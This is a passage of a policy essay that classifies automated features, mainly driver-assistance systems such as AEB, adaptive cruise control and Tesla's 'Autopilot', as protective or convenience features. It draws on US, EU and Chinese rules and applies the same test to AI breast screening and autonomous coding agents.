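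IIHS classifies features by their demonstrated effect. Cicchino requires strong evidence of a safety benefit, which puts the burden of proof on carmakers. Crash data have the advantage of reflecting how drivers adapt, but they come late. Cicchino's 2024 study covered cars from 2013 to 2019, while more than half of new vehicle series already offered partial automation by 2023. The study also measured crashes per mile, which leaves out harm from extra trips.

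### How vehicle rules treat the two kinds

Vehicle rules already treat protective and convenience features differently, usually without using those names. Governments increasingly require protective features but let carmakers decide whether to offer partial automation, though some regulate how it must work.

| | Protective features | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly all new vehicles have AEB through a voluntary commitment; a stricter federal standard is due in 2029, or 2031 under a proposed delay | No federal standard for driver monitoring |
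| European Union | AEB and intelligent speed assistance (ISA) required in all new cars since July 2024 | Optional, with approval under UN rules that include Regulation 171 |
| China | AEB required in new light-duty vehicles from January 2028 | Optional, with a mandatory safety standard from January 2027 |

In the United States, IIHS and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) persuaded 20 carmakers in 2016 to commit to putting AEB on at least 95 percent of their vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. IIHS announced on December 2, 2026, that the companies had met the final goal.

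The commitment set a low bar. A system could pass by slowing the car by 5 mph in each of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph. A car that slowed from 25 to 20 mph before hitting the target would still have 64 percent of its original kinetic energy. Many current systems do much better, but a buyer can't tell which ones from the name "automatic emergency braking" alone.

Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes the resulting rule, which covers forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. A car has about six times as much kinetic energy at that speed as at 25 mph. *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that a carmakers'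 group asked a court to overturn the rule and called the 62 mph requirement unrealistic.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving major carmakers' deadline for the automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models struggled to avoid collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. The proposal is open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline still stands. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

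Most new cars already have AEB, so the delay would postpone better performance rather than AEB itself. That improvement would come in some of the most dangerous conditions, including at night, when most pedestrian deaths occur. NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms. Even the full standard would not guarantee protection in crashes like those involving Ford's BlueCruise, because both cars were traveling above 62 mph, where the rule requires AEB to brake but not necessarily to avoid the collision.

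NHTSA's safety ratings for car buyers also favor protective features. The agency plans to add pedestrian automatic emergency braking, lane keeping assistance, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention, according to CBT News' *NHTSA delays 5-Star Safety Ratings, new crash prevention rules until 2027*. The additions do not include adaptive cruise control or lane centering.

Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars to have automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists. The requirement for intelligent speed assistance is weaker in practice, because a warning is enough to satisfy it and drivers can switch the system off for the rest of a trip. UN Regulation 171 applies to partial automation, which the UN calls "driver control assistance systems". It covers how these systems work, communicate with the driver and respond to failures, and how they are monitored after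 they go on sale.

China's mandatory standard for partial automation will affect more cars, since about 70 percent of new passenger cars there now have the technology, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard includes requirements for user training and data recording. Beijing News reports that it is more detailed than the UN regulation in areas such as driver monitoring, and that it adds test-track scenarios with pass criteria. An April 2026 draft required cars to check continuously whether drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. The draft gave newly approved models 13 months to comply after the standard takes effect, and existing models 25 months. If the final version kept those periods, some new cars could lack the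 required monitoring until early 2029.

The Chinese government also wanted to stop carmakers from obscuring the difference between driver assistance and self-driving. China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* cites "zero takeover" as an example of the advertising that an earlier draft was meant to curb.

### The "Autopilot" case

A product's name can shape how buyers classify it before they read any instructions. In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability." Tesla's marketing had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat."

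In December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that both names were misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for a month, according to the agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)."

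Tesla sued in February 2026 to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV never proved customers were confused. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, which is highly critical of Tesla, says that a poll by the company's own expert found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. The same share of the 1.1 million Full Self-Driving subscribers Tesla has reported would be about 370,000 people.

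Customers have had less success in a separate lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving claims. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that allowed Californians to sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). A ruling of this kind does not decide whether the advertising misled customers.

The case also shows a problem with classifying products by intended purpose. Tesla instructed drivers to supervise the system, but its marketing suggested they might not need to. The AI Act addresses this by counting both instructions and sales materials as evidence of what a provider intends.

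Changing a name doesn't change what the software does, and the DMV did not have to show that the old names caused crashes. To find out how much names matter, researchers could describe the same feature to randomly chosen people, using different names for it, and ask what the driver has to do. The IIHS survey of regular users couldn't isolate the effect of the name.

### A test for each function

The following test combines the three bases and adds the question of exposure. It is a synthesis, and no regulator or standards body uses it. For each function, it asks:

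1. When does it act? It may act only when harm is near, or throughout a routine task.
2. What does it make easier? This includes physical work, paying attention and checking someone else's work.
3. Can it change exposure? People might do more of the activity, or do it in worse conditions.
4. What evidence is there of its net effect? The best evidence reflects changes in behavior and counts harm from extra activity.

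The first two questions use the opening definitions to separate protective functions from conveniences. Reasonable evidence for a protective function consists of track tests, crash rates per mile, and data on false alarms and how many people switch it off. Before selling a convenience as a safety feature, the maker should show that it reduces total harm per user. Some functions are both and should meet both requirements.

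The earlier break-even formula can be turned around to set a minimum benefit. If a function raises exposure by a share x, it must cut harm per unit of exposure by at least

x/(1 + x).

For example, if a driving feature led people to drive 10 percent more miles, it would have to cut crashes per mile by about 9 percent (0.10 ÷ 1.10) to avoid increasing total crashes. This assumes the extra miles are as risky as the others.

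| Function | When it acts | What it makes easier | Can it change exposure? | Evidence of net effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Just before a collision | Nothing routine | Probably not | Strong: prevents about half of the crashes it targets | Protective |
| ACC | Continuously | Pedal work | Yes, by making long trips easier | Mixed: longer gaps, but more speeding in some studies | Convenience |
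| ISA that warns or restrains | Above the speed limit | Little | Probably not | Indirect: based on the link between speed and crashes | Protective, pending crash data |
| AI breast screening | At every examination | Reading mammograms | Yes, if the program screens more women | Good: a randomized trial, but without data on deaths | Both |
| Coding agent that acts without approval | Continuously | Writing code, running commands and supervising | Yes | Weak: little data on actual damage | Convenience |

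If a randomized trial found that drivers with adaptive cruise control (ACC) had fewer crashes in total, carmakers could fairly advertise that benefit. ACC would still be a convenience feature and might still need a cap on its set speed.

The classification of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) depends on what the car does with the speed limit. Under the power model with an exponent of 4, holding the Boston drivers to a 65 mph limit, instead of the 69.7 mph they averaged when driving manually, would cut fatal crashes by about 24 percent. A warning that drivers can ignore would probably achieve less. When Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control uses the detected limit to choose the cruising speed, it is a convenience because it spares the driver from adjusting the speed. The same camera and map can therefore support both protective and convenience functions.

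AI breast screening also has two functions: it reduces the number of readings radiologists must do and helps them find cancer. The Swedish trial tested these together, so it doesn't show what either would do alone. The number of women screened was fixed in the trial, but a health service could use the time saved to screen more women. At the trial's specificity of 98.5 percent, screening another 100,000 women without cancer would produce about 1,500 false alarms. Whether the extra screening was worthwhile would depend on how many women it helped.

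A coding agent that acts without approval saves more work than one that asks first, because the developer no longer reviews each action. The automated check in Anthropic's auto mode is a separate function that is both protective and convenient. Auto mode users submit about 25 percent more proposed code changes. If auto mode causes the whole increase, harm per change would have to fall by 20 percent (0.25 ÷ 1.25) to keep total harm the same.

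A company selling such an agent should therefore report serious incidents per developer or project, as well as the share of dangerous commands that the check misses. EU rules on safety components would not normally require this, because a coding agent usually isn't part of a regulated product.

### Can regulators separate functions that share software?

Functions that share software or sensors are harder to study individually, but regulators can usually still classify them separately. On the Nissan Rogue, lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance came in a package with a system that detected pedestrians, so comparing cars with and without the package can't show how much each function contributed. But the functions still do different things for the driver. Tesla, for example, can suspend automated steering as a penalty while leaving a car's emergency features on.

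Protective and convenience features that share a part can also fail together. If one camera supports both lane centering and automatic emergency braking, dirt on the lens could disable lane centering along with the braking that the driver needs when lane centering fails. Regulators should test what happens to every function when a shared part stops working.

Classifying features separately makes less sense when one system does all the driving. For a driverless taxi, regulators would do better to compare its total harm, including harm from any extra trips it prompts, with that of the travel it replaces.

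### Does convenience help to sell protection?

Some buyers may pay for safety equipment only because it comes with something they enjoy every day. If BMW had sold its more capable automatic emergency braking separately from adaptive cruise control, some buyers might have chosen only the cruise control.

The argument for bundling was stronger when AEB was optional. Now that nearly all new American vehicles have it, carmakers have less need to use convenience to sell it. Bundling can also deny better protection to people who don't want the convenience, such as BMW buyers who declined ACC. Carmakers could solve this simply by making the best available protective version standard on each model and letting buyers choose the convenience features.

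In a 2024 paper, Maheshri and colleagues opposed a government mandate for driver assistance. They argued that buyers understood the benefits and were willing to pay for them, so a mandate would mainly burden people who valued the equipment at less than its cost. Carmakers had also made the equipment more widely available without a mandate, from about 10 percent of models in 2010 to 53 percent in 2018.

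The corrected estimates weaken this argument because they imply that the reduction in fatal accidents is worth less than half the average price of a basic package. Buyers may be overestimating the safety benefit, or paying partly for fewer repairs and the convenience of adaptive cruise control. The second explanation would support the idea that convenience helps sell protection, but not that buyers judge the safety benefit accurately. A buyer's willingness to pay is also a poor measure of how much pedestrian automatic emergency braking is worth to people outside the car.

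### Does evidence of harm come too late?

Regulators can't wait for years of crash data before classifying a new product, but they can classify it provisionally using two kinds of evidence. Before selling the product, the company can describe when a function acts and what work it saves. A small trial can then show whether people use the product more or become less attentive. Regulators can change the classification when they have data on harm.

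How long this takes depends largely on the size of the effect. By the earlier estimate, detecting a 5 percent change in all crashes would take about 275,000 cars in each group for a year. If a new protective feature halved rear-end striking crashes, detecting that would take only about 22,000 cars in each group, based on the crash rate for cars without AEB and the same 80 percent chance of detection. A small increase in harm could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than carmakers would need to prove a large benefit.

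This is a reason to put safeguards on convenience features from the start. It is also a reason to release major software updates in stages, since a favorable result for one version may not apply to the next.

### May users accept the risk for themselves?

People reasonably accept some risk in exchange for comfort. A driver who finds long trips exhausting may value lane centering even if it slightly raises the chance of a crash. Drivers can still make that choice if lane centering is classified as a convenience, but the seller must describe the risk honestly, because someone who thinks the car can drive itself has not made an informed choice.

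The argument is weaker when other people bear the risk. Suppose lane centering is worth $5 to a driver on one trip, but the driver's inattention adds $3 to the expected cost of crashes for the driver and another $3 for everyone else. The driver has a reason to use the feature because they come out $2 ahead, even though the driver and everyone else together lose $1.

When people use AI products in medicine and software, mistakes often harm patients or customers rather than the user. Regulators therefore have a stronger case for requiring safeguards in these products than in products that endanger only their users.
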